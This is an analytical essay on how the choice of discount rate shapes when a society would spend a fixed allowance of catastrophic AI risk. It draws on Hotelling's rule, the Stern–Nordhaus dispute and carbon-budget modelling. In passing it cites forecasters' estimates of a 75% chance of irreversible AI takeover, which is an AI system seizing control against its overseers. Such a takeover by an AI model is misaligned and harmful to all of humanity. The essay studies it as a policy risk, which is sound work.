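# The choice of discount rate and the case for taking catastrophic AI risk early

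## A fixed allowance of catastrophic risk, and what a discount rate does

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which people mark down future costs and benefits when comparing them with present ones. Governments use one to judge whether a flood barrier is worth building. Economists have argued for decades over the right rate for climate policy, where the costs fall now and many of the benefits arrive after the people who paid are dead.

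Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem. Some researchers think advanced AI could cause human extinction or make humanity permanently lose control over its own future. AI may also bring very large benefits, but perhaps not without some risk. Suppose a society sets a limit on the total catastrophic risk it will accept from AI over a century. It still has to decide when to take that risk, which depends a good deal on how much it cares about later years compared with earlier ones.

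### Hazard, survival and the allowance

The *hazard rate*, h, is the chance of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. A hazard rate of 0.1% a year sums to 1% over ten years. The *survival probability*, S, is the chance that no catastrophe has happened by a given date. It equals e raised to the power of minus the hazard summed up to that date. After the ten years in this example, S = e^(−0.01), or 99.005%.

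A summed hazard of 1% means a 0.995% chance of catastrophe. The probability is slightly lower because a catastrophe can strike only once, so each later year's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already happened. The difference is negligible when the summed hazard is small but matters when it is large. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), an economist's model of how regulators might slow AI development, uses monthly hazards. A hazard of 1% a month for a year sums to 12% and gives a probability of about 11%, while a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a summed hazard of about 139%.

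The *risk allowance*, B, is a fixed ceiling on the hazard from AI summed over all years. Ten years at 0.1% use up an allowance of 1%. So does one year at 1%, or a century at 0.01%. *Front-loading* means using more of the allowance in early years than in later ones. Here are three ways to use the same 1%:

| Schedule | Hazard | Survival to year 10 | To year 50 | To year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
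| All at once | 1% in year 1, then none | 99.00% | 99.00% | 99.00% |
| Evenly | 0.01% every year | 99.90% | 99.50% | 99.00% |
| Mostly late | 0.1% in total over 90 years, then 0.09% a year for ten | 99.99% | 99.94% | 99.00% |

The chance of surviving the century depends only on the total risk, so it is the same under all three schedules. The schedules differ in how much of the century a catastrophe would take away. Under the first, any catastrophe comes at the start, and the whole century is lost. Under the last, most of the risk comes after ninety years that might have been lost under the other two.

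The reason to take the risk early is that it comes with the technology, so taking it sooner usually brings the benefits sooner. Apart from the extra years lost if a catastrophe comes earlier, the main reason to wait is that safety research may make the same system less dangerous to launch later, so that a 1% risk would allow more AI in 2060 than it does today.

All this assumes that a society can shift risk from one time to another, which is only partly true. Gan borrows a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom between *state* hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, and *step* hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Developers can postpone step hazard because it depends on how far they advance. State hazard accrues every month, so a society that builds a dangerous system and then pauses keeps using up its risk allowance during the pause.

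Treating risk as something that can be used up is also odd. Surviving a round of Russian roulette does not shorten the rest of a person's life. Similarly, a society that has used its full 1% by 2040 and come through intact could reasonably ask why it should not allow itself another 1%. The allowance limits total risk only if later decision-makers agree to count past risk against it. The all-at-once schedule depends most on that agreement, because it takes the entire risk at the start in return for a promise of ninety-nine years with none.

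### Discount factors and the Ramsey rule

A *discount factor* is what one unit of something in the future counts for today. At a yearly rate δ, compounding continuously, one unit of welfare t years from now counts for e^(−δt). Take a unit of welfare fifty years away:

- at 0.1% a year it counts for 0.95 of a unit today
- at 1.5%, 0.47
- at 3%, 0.22

Over a hundred years the figures are 0.90, 0.22 and 0.05. Small differences in the rate therefore have large effects over a century, and at 3% discounting removes almost all the value of welfare that far away. If welfare continued at a constant level forever, the fifty-year figures would also be the share of the future's total discounted value that lies beyond year 50. At 0.1%, nearly all of the value that an extinction today would destroy lies more than fifty years away, compared with less than a quarter at 3%.

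The discounting formula is the survival formula with the discount rate in place of the hazard rate. This is one reason economists often cite the chance of extinction as a ground for discounting.

So far the rate applies to welfare itself. Economists call it *pure time preference*, δ: the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. But most cost-benefit analysis deals in money or consumption, and there a second reason for discounting comes in. If people in 2080 are much richer than people today, an extra thousand dollars will do less for them. The *Ramsey rule*, after the Cambridge mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey, combines the two:

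r = δ + ηg

Here r is the consumption discount rate, which applies to benefits measured in money, and g is the annual growth rate of consumption per person. The term η (eta) is how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person with twice the income; if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

The rule assumes that an extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−η) to someone who already consumes c. If consumption grows at rate g, then after t years it is e^(gt) times as high, so an extra unit is worth e^(−ηgt) times as much as today. Pure time preference multiplies this by e^(−δt), giving e^(−(δ+ηg)t), so the consumption discount rate is δ + ηg. With δ at 1%, η at 1.5 and g at 2%, the rate is 4%, and three of those four percentage points come from growth.

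It matters a lot whether r is high because of δ, the rate of pure time preference, or because people in the future are expected to be richer. Their being richer is a reason to give less weight to their losing a few dollars, but not to extinction. The dispute between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over climate change was partly about δ.

The basic effect of discounting welfare at a higher rate is to favor taking catastrophic risk early. The higher rate gives more weight to AI's early benefits relative to its later ones, and less weight to the distant years that an early catastrophe would destroy.

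### Limits on AI risk in practice

CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, which reviews nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, found that government agencies commonly set numerical limits on risk in these industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable.

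Those standards limit a rate, so twice as many flight-hours at the same standard means twice the total risk. A risk allowance is stricter because it limits the total. If activity doubles, the risk per unit of activity has to halve.

AI has little of either kind. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen developers promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They mostly produced *capability thresholds*, descriptions of what a model can do that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, for instance, includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, but the definition contains no probability. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve developers and put every one below 25% on defining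 how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" that nobody could measure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also describes the existing definitions as largely qualitative or capability-based. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" but gives no number.

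Where numbers do appear, they usually measure how severe an event would be, not how likely it is. xAI counts an event as catastrophic above 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Legislators in California and New York chose death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's draft of a federal bill would let the government block a model that threatens similar levels of harm, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). All three thresholds cover events far smaller than extinction.

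Developers also tend to judge *marginal* risk, the extra danger compared with a baseline such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that when the baseline keeps moving, absolute risk can climb without anyone noticing. A ceiling on cumulative risk is the natural remedy, since every small increase would count towards it.

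*How to pace the US frontier*, from a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, comes closest to proposing such a ceiling. It suggests that the US government could require each company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1% per month, as judged by outside assessors. In its worked example, racing from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts takes eighteen months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might reduce that to around 40%. If three companies each incurred a 1% risk every month for eighteen months, the risks would sum to 54%, or about 42% when compounded, so the monthly limit is roughly consistent with the 40% figure.

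But the proposal caps only the monthly rate of risk, so the total risk depends on how long the process lasts. If it lasted thirty months, the longest that Gan's scenario allows, the same three companies could reach a summed hazard of 90% and a 59% chance of catastrophe without exceeding the monthly limit.

The phrase "risk budget" appears in the technical literature with a different meaning. *CENTRY* (2026) divides a risk budget among a system's data, hardware and models and checks it at each instant, without adding up risk over years. No developer or government is known to have adopted a cumulative numerical ceiling on catastrophic AI risk. The allowance is an analytical device that holds total risk constant to isolate the question of when to take it.

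### The objection that the probabilities are worthless

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of existential risk from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but there is no past record of anything like extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by using physics and extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds after months of paid debate.

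Track records can't settle the question either. The essay compares two hypothetical forecasters, one who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same except when it is below 1%, and then gives 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a standard scoring rule, it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

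Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* makes the related complaint that once extinction enters a calculation, almost any sacrifice looks tolerable by comparison. A fixed ceiling on risk weakens this objection a little, because the stakes then affect only when to accept the risk, not how much to accept.

The unreliability of risk estimates is a strong objection to using an allowance as a working regulation. It is hard to see who could certify that a country had used 0.4% of its 1%. Even people who favour numerical limits concede much of this. Koessler and colleagues call AI risk estimates highly unreliable and want thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, and the AI Futures Project admits that the assessments behind its monthly cap would be subjective.

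Uncertainty about the total allowance, B, matters much less when comparing schedules. Each year's hazard is B times that year's share of the allowance. When B is small, the expected loss from catastrophe is close to B times the average of what a catastrophe would destroy in each year, weighted by those shares. Because B multiplies the loss under every schedule, it doesn't affect their ranking. In the table above, counting only years within the century and not discounting them, the all-at-once schedule loses about twice as many expected years of survival as the even one and about ten times as many as the late one. Those ratios are nearly the same whether the true total is 0.1% or 5%, so they are useful even to someone who distrusts every published estimate. The approximation gets rough at 40%.

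The comparison still requires estimates of *relative* risk. The ranking stays the same if assessors overstate the hazard tenfold in every year, but it may change if they judge today's systems well and the systems of 2060 badly. The hardest relative quantity to estimate is how quickly safety work makes a given system less dangerous, and as Gan points out, nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. Writing down a guess at least shows people where they disagree, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) claims this benefit for numerical risk estimates generally.

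AI as Normal Technology recommends that governments choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and still help if the risk is negligible. A ranking of schedules that holds for any total can meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because a ceiling that slows AI down has a downside even if the danger never existed.

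## How the discount rate sets the pace at which the allowance is used

Suppose first that the timing of risk matters only because it decides when AI's benefits arrive. Each year, society accepts some hazard h and gets benefits b(h), such as new medicines or faster research. More hazard brings more benefit, but with diminishing returns, since people will pick the most valuable uses of AI first. Society wants to maximize total discounted benefits, and the yearly hazards must sum to B.

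This model leaves out the value lost if a catastrophe comes early. An early catastrophe would cut off all the later benefits, which the model still counts. This very large omission makes early risk look better than it should, but the model isolates one effect of discounting that is simple enough to work out exactly.

### Why use of the allowance falls over time

Imagine moving a small slice of hazard from year 20 to this year. This year's benefits rise by the size of the slice times b′(h), the *marginal benefit*, which is the extra benefit from slightly more hazard. Year 20 loses the slice times its own marginal benefit, and that loss counts for e^(−20d) as much, where d is the discount rate. If the gain is larger than the loss, society should make the move. If it is smaller, society should move some hazard the other way. Under the best plan, neither move helps, and the same goes for every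 pair of years. This gives the condition

b′(h(t)) = λe^(dt)

where λ is the marginal benefit at the start. So marginal benefit has to rise over time at the discount rate. With diminishing returns it can rise only if the hazard falls, which means that at any positive discount rate society uses less of its allowance each year than the year before. The rate d stands for δ if b measures welfare, and for r if b measures money.

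The logic comes from Hotelling's *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (1931). If the profit on a tonne of copper will grow more slowly than the rate of interest, a mine owner does better to dig it up now and bank the money. If the profit will grow faster, the owner does better to leave the copper in the ground. Owners will spread their digging over many years only if the profit per tonne rises at exactly the rate of interest. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares decisions about waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, adds that this rule determines only how fast the profit per tonne grows, while the size of the stock determines its level.

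The AI allowance works the same way. The discount rate and the shape of the benefits determine what share of the allowance goes to each year, and B only scales the whole schedule. In the cases worked below, a society that doubled its allowance would double the hazard in every year without changing the shares.

### The logarithmic case

To get numbers, assume that b(h) = ln h, so that every doubling of a year's hazard adds the same amount of benefit. Marginal benefit is then 1/h, and the condition becomes h(t) = e^(−dt)/λ. Summed over all future years, this comes to 1/(λd), which must equal B. So λ = 1/(dB), and

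h(t) = dB e^(−dt)

The share of the allowance used in the first T years is 1 − e^(−dT), which means society always uses the allowance at a yearly rate of d times whatever is left. The figures below are calculations from this formula, not published estimates. The last column assumes instead that the allowance covers a single century and then expires.

| Discount rate | Used in first 20 years | Used in first 100 years | Used in first 20 years if the allowance covers only a century |
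|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 21% |
| 1.4% | 24% | 75% | 32% |
| 1.5% | 26% | 78% | 33% |
| 5.5% | 67% | 99.6% | 67% |

The four rates come from the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus. Stern's rate of pure time preference is 0.1% and Nordhaus's is 1.5%. Their consumption discount rates are 1.4% and 5.5%, respectively. Raising the rate from 0.1% to 5.5% increases the share of the allowance used in the first twenty years from almost nothing to two thirds.

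The 2% figure is so low because the allowance has to last forever, and a society that discounts at 0.1% saves most of it for people living centuries from now. If the allowance covers only a century, the same society uses 21% in the first twenty years, barely more than the 20% it would use by spreading the risk evenly. At 5.5%, the time limit makes almost no difference, because almost nothing is left after a century anyway. For a patient society, the length of time the allowance has to cover can matter more than the exact discount rate.

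### How diminishing returns change the pace

The logarithm was a convenient choice, and there is no strong reason to think that AI's benefits follow it. A more general assumption is that marginal benefit equals h^(−θ), so that doubling a year's hazard divides the marginal benefit by 2^θ. The logarithmic case is θ = 1. A higher θ means that returns diminish faster. The best schedule then has the hazard falling at a rate of d/θ a year, and the share used in the first T years is 1 − e^(−dT/θ). For the first twenty years of an allowance that lasts forever, the same sort of calculation gives:

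| Discount rate | Slow diminishing returns (θ = ½) | Logarithmic (θ = 1) | Fast diminishing returns (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 1.4% | 43% | 24% | 13% |
| 1.5% | 45% | 26% | 14% |
| 5.5% | 89% | 67% | 42% |

When returns diminish slowly, taking a lot of risk in one year is almost as useful as spreading the same risk over ten, so there is little reason to delay the benefits. If returns didn't diminish at all, any positive discount rate would favor using the entire allowance at once. When returns diminish fast, more AI in the same year adds little, and society does better to spread the risk out.

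So the discount rate alone doesn't determine the pace. A society that discounts at 5.5% with θ = 2 uses 42% of the allowance in the first twenty years, about the same as one that discounts at 1.4% with θ = ½. And θ is very hard to guess for AI. Hospitals and companies can absorb only so much new technology in a year, which suggests that returns diminish fast. But much of the benefit may depend on reaching a particular level of capability, such as a system that can run a drug program by itself, and then taking half the risk might bring much less than half the benefit.

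The model also treats the benefits of a year's hazard as lasting only that year, though many, such as a new drug, would last longer. If the benefits of each year's risk continue at the same level forever, they are worth 1/d times as much as a single year of them. That multiplier is the same for every year, so the best schedule doesn't change. Over a limited period, the best schedule shifts toward earlier use, because early discoveries have more years in which to produce benefits.

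### Safety progress inside the model

*Why wait?* contrasts Hotelling's problem, in which a resource such as copper doesn't grow while it stays in the ground, with the economics of saving, in which capital can grow if left alone. Safety research makes the allowance more like capital. If the risk of launching a given AI system falls at a rate s per year, a unit of hazard in year t allows e^(st) times as much AI as it does today, which seems like a good reason to wait.

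Safety progress makes each later unit of hazard more productive, but it also leaves later people better supplied with AI, so they need an extra unit less. In the logarithmic case, these effects cancel exactly, so the schedule is the same as in the first table for any value of s.

For other values of θ they don't cancel. The hazard falls at a yearly rate of (d − (1 − θ)s)/θ. With θ = ½, a discount rate of 1.5% and safety progress of 3% a year, that rate is zero, so the best schedule spreads the allowance evenly over the century. Faster progress would make the hazard rise over time. With θ = 2 and the same rates, safety progress increases early use: the hazard falls by 2.25% a year, compared with 0.75% if there were no progress. People in the future will get plenty of AI from a small share of the allowance, so people today can use more of it. This conclusion would be alarming if the model were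 complete, but it counts only benefits. It ignores a second advantage of safety progress, which is that waiting for it delays the date at which society might lose everything.

### When the discount rate hardly matters

All of these figures assume that society can spread the risk over decades, but much of the current debate is about a far shorter period. Gan's scenario runs for eighteen months at full speed and thirty at most. Over thirty months, even a rate of 5.5% would have the hazard fall by only about 13% in the logarithmic case, so discounting gives almost no guidance about timing on that scale.

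The hazard in Gan's scenario also moves in the opposite direction. At full speed, the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20, and three quarters of the total comes in the last three months. More capable systems are more dangerous, and capability grows fastest near the end, when AI is doing much of the research. A developer can't choose to take the risk of the last step first. So the depletion model describes a race between laboratories poorly. It better fits a slow process in which governments decide every few years how much risky AI to allow.

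### Evidence from carbon budgets

Nobody has managed a risk allowance, but economists have studied a similar problem for years. A *carbon budget* is the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit while staying below a given temperature limit. Governments have to decide how much of it to use early, and the discount rate affects the answer much as Hotelling's rule suggests.

Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, first solved a small model in which a planner meets a carbon budget by 2100 at the lowest discounted cost. In that model, the best carbon price rises at the discount rate, as the profit on copper does. They then used WITCH, a detailed thirteen-region model of the world's economy and energy system. They combined seven carbon budgets, from 400 to 1,600 billion tonnes, with eight average discount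 rates, from 1% to 8%, and three assumptions about technology for removing carbon from the air. They ran all 168 combinations, and the software reported four as infeasible.

Here are their results for a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes, with all the removal technologies available:

| | 2% discount rate | 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020, per tonne | $55 | $21 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $289 | $1,093 |
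| Year of net-zero emissions | 2079 | 2072 |
| Overshoot of the budget | 16% | 46% |

The prices follow Hotelling's rule closely. A rise from $55 to $289 in eighty years is about 2.1% a year, and a rise from $21 to $1,093 is about 4.9%. At the higher rate, carbon is cheaper now, so people emit more now and later generations have to emit less.

The higher discount rate brings net zero *earlier* because of the overshoot. At 5%, the world emits far more than its budget in the early decades and then has to remove the excess from the air, so emissions must fall below zero sooner and further. The extra removal comes to about 300 billion tonnes over the century.

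Emmerling and colleagues also found that at a 5% discount rate, cutting emissions costs people living in 2080–2110 about four times as large a share of their income as it costs people living in 2020–2050. At 2–3%, the shares are roughly equal. Partly for this reason, they recommend a rate of 2–3% instead of the 5–6% that detailed climate models usually use.

This is good evidence that the discount rate can have a large effect on how a fixed total is used, even in a model far more detailed than a one-line formula, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect for AI. Across all the runs, each additional percentage point on the discount rate raised the overshoot by about 7 percentage points. The increase was only 1.6 points when planting forests was the only way to remove carbon, and 11.7 when the full set of removal technologies was available. Much of the effect therefore came from the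 option of emitting more now and removing the carbon later. A risk of extinction can't be undone after it has been taken, so the largest of these effects have no counterpart for AI.

A more serious difference is that an AI catastrophe could end all later benefits. If the world emits too much carbon in the 2030s, the people of 2080 will be worse off but can pay to clean some of it up, whereas if an AI catastrophe kills everyone in the 2030s, there will be no people in 2080. The carbon study also leaves damage out of the comparison and looks only at the cost of cutting emissions. For carbon this is a tolerable shortcut, because total emissions largely determine the eventual warming and the budget already limits those. An AI allowance limits the *probability* of catastrophe but not how much a catastrophe would destroy, which depends a great deal on when it comes.

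Regulators could cap the yearly hazard as well as the total allowance. *Optimal Abatement Schedules for Excess Carbon Emissions Towards a Net-Zero Target* (2026) does this for carbon, combining a total budget with a maximum rate of emission, and also lets the remaining budget drift up and down at random. With an allowance of 1% and a discount rate of 5.5%, the logarithmic schedule starts at a hazard of 0.055% a year. Under a cap of 0.03%, society would stay at the cap for about fifteen years and then reduce the hazard. It would use 58% of the allowance in the first twenty years instead of 67%, so a fairly strict cap, at just over half the starting hazard, removes only a modest part of the front-loading.

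### Does the allowance replenish?

Under the 5.5% schedule, people living a hundred years from now would inherit 0.4% of the original allowance. If that allowance was a 1% chance of catastrophe, they would have a 0.004% chance left for the rest of time. They could well argue for a fresh 1%, since the risks their ancestors took no longer endanger anyone. A carbon budget is different, because much of the carbon people emitted a century earlier is still in the air.

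Their argument is correct as a claim about conditional probability. Given that humanity has survived so far, past hazard is irrelevant to its chance of surviving the next century. But the ceiling applied to the chance, as seen from the start, that a catastrophe would *ever* happen, and refilling the allowance removes that ceiling. If society uses 1% every twenty years, the hazard sums to 5% over a century, which gives a 4.9% chance of catastrophe. If society continues this forever, the sum grows without limit and the survival probability approaches zero.

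A refill does more harm the more of the allowance society has already used. Suppose society follows the logarithmic schedule with a 1% allowance, but every twenty years it ignores the risk it has already taken and starts again with the full 1%. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the refills raise the hazard over a century only from 0.095% to 0.099%, because each one replaces very little. At 5.5%, society uses much more of the allowance before each refill, so the hazard more than triples, from 1.0% to 3.3%.

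The problem gets worse if people expect the refill. If they know they will get a fresh 1% in year 20, they have no reason to leave any of the old allowance unused in year 19. Even the society that discounts at 0.1% would then use the full 1% in every twenty-year period, and the century's total would be 5% at any discount rate.

Reconsidering the plan causes this problem only if planners forget the risk already taken. If society redoes the calculation in year 20 with whatever allowance it has left, it gets the rest of the original schedule, because the rule is always to use the allowance at a rate of d times what remains. If planners continually forget past risk, they face a full allowance every day and accept a constant hazard of dB a year, so the allowance becomes a speed limit. The AI Futures Project's suggested cap of 1% a month for each company renews in the same way, and the proposal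 lets the government loosen it if China accelerates.

A better reason to revise the allowance is that surviving a period of risk is some evidence that the systems were safer than the assessors feared. This evidence is weak if the risk was small. If assessors think the risk society has just run was equally likely to be 1% or 10%, surviving it lowers the probability that it was 10% only from 50% to about 48%. Direct evidence about the systems, such as results from a reliable method of detecting dangerous goals, could justify a much larger revision.

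The argument about replenishment may be an argument against having an allowance at all. If each risk is worth taking when weighed against its benefits, society should weigh each one and ignore the lifetime total. This is probably right for a single decision-maker who expects to keep judging well. A fixed ceiling makes more sense if people don't trust those who will decide later, or if the companies taking the risk get most of the benefit while everyone shares the danger. But in those cases it would be strange to let the same people decide when the allowance starts again.

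## The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over how much the future counts

In 2006 Stern completed a review of the economics of climate change, nearly 700 pages long, for the British government. He called for steep cuts in emissions beginning almost at once. Most economists who modeled the problem favored small cuts that would grow over the century. The best known of them was Nordhaus, of Yale, who had built DICE, a model that joins the world economy to the climate. In 2007 he published a critical review of Stern's work. Both men used the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, but they put different numbers into it:

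| | δ | η | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | about 5.5% |

A million dollars of damage a century from now is worth about $247,000 today at Stern's discount rate and about $4,000 at Nordhaus's. Because of this gap, they could have agreed on all the climate science and still recommended different policies.

Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, got an even larger gap by setting δ and g at 2% and η at 2. He called these values a "trio of twos" and guessed that most economists would find them reasonable. They give r = 6%, at which a loss in a hundred years counts for one hundredth of what it does at Stern's rate.

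### How much of the gap comes from δ, and how much from η

Weitzman reduced the dispute to one calculation, in which the world can give up 1% of its income now to prevent a loss of 5% of its income in a hundred years. Growth at rate g makes the later 5% a larger amount of money, and discounting at rate r makes that money count for less. The ratio of benefit to cost is therefore 5e^(100(g − r)), with g and r as decimals.

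Under the Ramsey rule, r − g equals δ + (η − 1)g. Stern sets η to 1, which reduces r − g to δ, so with his values the ratio is 4.5 whatever the growth rate. With the trio of twos, it is about one tenth.

The same sum can show what each parameter does by itself. These figures put Nordhaus's values into Weitzman's formula, with growth at 2%:

| | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1% | 4.5 | 0.6 |
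| δ = 1.5% | 1.1 | 0.15 |

Starting from Stern's values, raising δ alone leaves the investment barely worth making, and raising η alone makes it a bad one. By this reckoning, whether future generations matter as much as the present one is the smaller part of the dispute, though people often describe it as the whole. Someone who counts every generation equally can still reject Stern's policy on the grounds that people in 2100 will be richer and better able to bear the loss.

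Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about the basis for choosing a discount rate. Stern treated δ and η as ethical judgments that a government has to make and defend. Nordhaus chose them so that DICE would reproduce the returns people actually earn on capital. For that purpose, it hardly matters how the total is divided between the two, as he showed by running DICE three times. The best carbon tax for 2015 was about $35 per ton of carbon with his own values and about $360 with Stern's. In the third run, he kept Stern's δ of 0.1% but raised η to about 3, which brought the return on capital back to the observed level, and the best policy was almost the same as in the first run.

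### The case against pure time preference

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that, considered impartially, when someone lives can't affect how much their happiness matters. Ramsey, and later Stern, took the same view. In the 1928 paper on saving that introduced his rule, Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and put it down to a weak imagination.

The argument has two premises. The first is that a person should not count for less merely because of when they live. The second is that governments should weigh different generations impartially.

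The first premise is hard to deny in a concrete case. Suppose a waste store will leak either in ten years, injuring one person, or in 110 years, injuring four people equally badly. At a δ of 1.5%, a planner should prefer the later leak, because the four later injuries together count for about 0.9 of the early one. Few people think an injury matters less because it happens a thousand miles away, and it isn't clear why it should matter less because it happens a hundred years later.

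People have other reasons to worry less about the later leak. Someone might repair the store before then, doctors might have better treatments, or nobody might be living nearby. A planner can include these possibilities in the estimates of how likely and how severe the injuries are. Sidgwick made an exception for uncertainty, including uncertainty about whether later people will exist. Stern's 0.1% is the same kind of exception, because it represents the chance of extinction.

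Ramsey wasn't consistent about this. In a 1925 talk to a Cambridge discussion society, he considered the eventual cooling of the world and the death of everything in it, and said that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing." But he was describing his own feelings, and he could have replied that such feelings about distant disasters show a weak imagination.

The second premise is more open to doubt, and most of the serious arguments for a positive δ attack it.

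### What saving and interest rates can show

According to this argument, if people valued later welfare almost as much as present welfare, they would save much more, which would push interest rates down. Since returns on capital are well above 1.4%, people must discount more heavily than Stern does.

The weaker of the two arguments is that market rates reveal how much people think the future should count. But interest rates mostly reflect how people trade off consumption between years of their own lives. Borrowing for a holiday shows that someone is impatient for the holiday, not that they think a child born in 2090 matters less than one born today. Market rates also leave out the preferences of people not yet born, whose welfare is at stake.

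Even a perfectly measured interest rate wouldn't be enough to determine δ. Weitzman points out that a δ of zero and an η of 3 would also give his 6%. Markets also have more than one rate, because safe government bonds have historically returned far less than shares. Weitzman accepts that Stern's rate is too low but says economists know much less about the right one than they usually admit. Stern (2013), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, blames some of the errors in this literature on overlooking the problems with market information, and others on paying too little attention to how large the damages could be.

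The better argument is about opportunity cost and doesn't depend on anyone's ethics. A dollar invested at 5.5% grows to about $245 in a century. If spending a dollar today on cutting emissions would prevent only $50 of damage in 2107, people then would be better off if their ancestors had invested the dollar and left them the proceeds. So even a planner with a δ of zero should compare climate policy with the best alternative investment.

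This is a strong argument provided that somebody makes the investment and no one spends it in the meantime. It also requires that money can make up for what later people lose, as it probably can for lost crop yields.

### Deference to what people want

Nordhaus complained that Stern had taken the position of a planner for the whole world, perhaps "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire." The democratic argument behind the joke is that if most citizens discount the future, a government that refuses to do so replaces their values with those of its advisers.

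The obvious reply is that the people who will bear the consequences can't vote, and a majority's preference about other people's lives doesn't deserve the same deference as its preference about its own retirement. This reply is awkward, though, because no living electorate can consult the unborn, and someone has to decide for them. Deference to the majority may well explain which policies a government has the authority to adopt, but it is a poor reason to think those policies are right.

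How much people save privately also doesn't necessarily reflect what they want as citizens. People who save little for themselves may still vote for a national park, because they want one to exist and will pay their share if everyone else does. Inferring a public δ from private saving ignores this difference.

### Special duties to the living

*Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* (Beckerman and Hepburn, 2007) criticizes Stern for ignoring *agent-relative* ethics, the view that a person's obligations depend on who they are and how others are related to them. Beckerman and Hepburn trace the idea to David Hume and think it probably matches how people around the world feel about later generations. Parents may put their own children before strangers without believing that their children are objectively worth more. A generation might likewise give extra weight to itself, its children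 and its grandchildren.

This is the best argument for departing from Stern's near-zero rate, because it accepts that all lives are equally valuable and disputes only whether governments must act as if they had no special ties to anyone. But it doesn't support a constant yearly rate. At a δ of 1.5%, people living 300 years from now count for less than a quarter as much as people living 200 years from now, even though no one alive today has a closer relationship with the earlier group. Special duties might justify high weights for the next few generations and lower, roughly equal weights for everyone after them.

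Special duties also depend on who is deciding. People alive in 2100 will have special duties to one another, and they may reject the weights that their great-grandparents assigned to them.

### The saving that a near-zero rate demands

The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta, in a 2007 commentary on Stern, accepted a δ of 0.1% but thought η = 1 absurdly low. He asked how much a society with Stern's values for both ought to save. Suppose capital earns 4% a year, the population is constant and technology doesn't improve. Consumption should then grow at (4% − δ)/η, which is 3.9% a year. All growth has to come from saving, so the society must reinvest 3.9 of every 4 percentage points it earns, a saving rate of 97.5%. The present generation would live on 2.5% of its income for the benefit of richer descendants.

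If δ stays at 0.1%, raising η to 3 lowers the required saving to 32.5%. The absurd figure therefore comes from combining a near-zero δ with a low η, and a critic can reject either one.

A defender of Stern can also object to the assumption about technology. If technical progress makes people richer anyway, they need to save less. In the textbook growth model, the long-run saving rate is capital's share of income multiplied by g/r. With a capital share of 30% and Stern's values, the rate is 28%, which is high by the standards of most countries but possible. Nordhaus's values give about 11%.

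Nordhaus gave a different example of extreme demands, in which scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate that will destroy 0.1% of world consumption every year forever, starting in 2200. He calculated that on Stern's assumptions it would be worth giving up 56% of one year's world consumption to remove it. With η = 1, welfare is the logarithm of consumption, so losing 0.1% of consumption lowers welfare by about 0.001 units in any year, however rich people have become. Those losses, discounted at 0.1% a year and summed from two centuries ahead to infinity, come to 0.82 units. An immediate loss of 56% of one year's consumption lowers welfare by the same amount, since ln 0.44 is −0.82.

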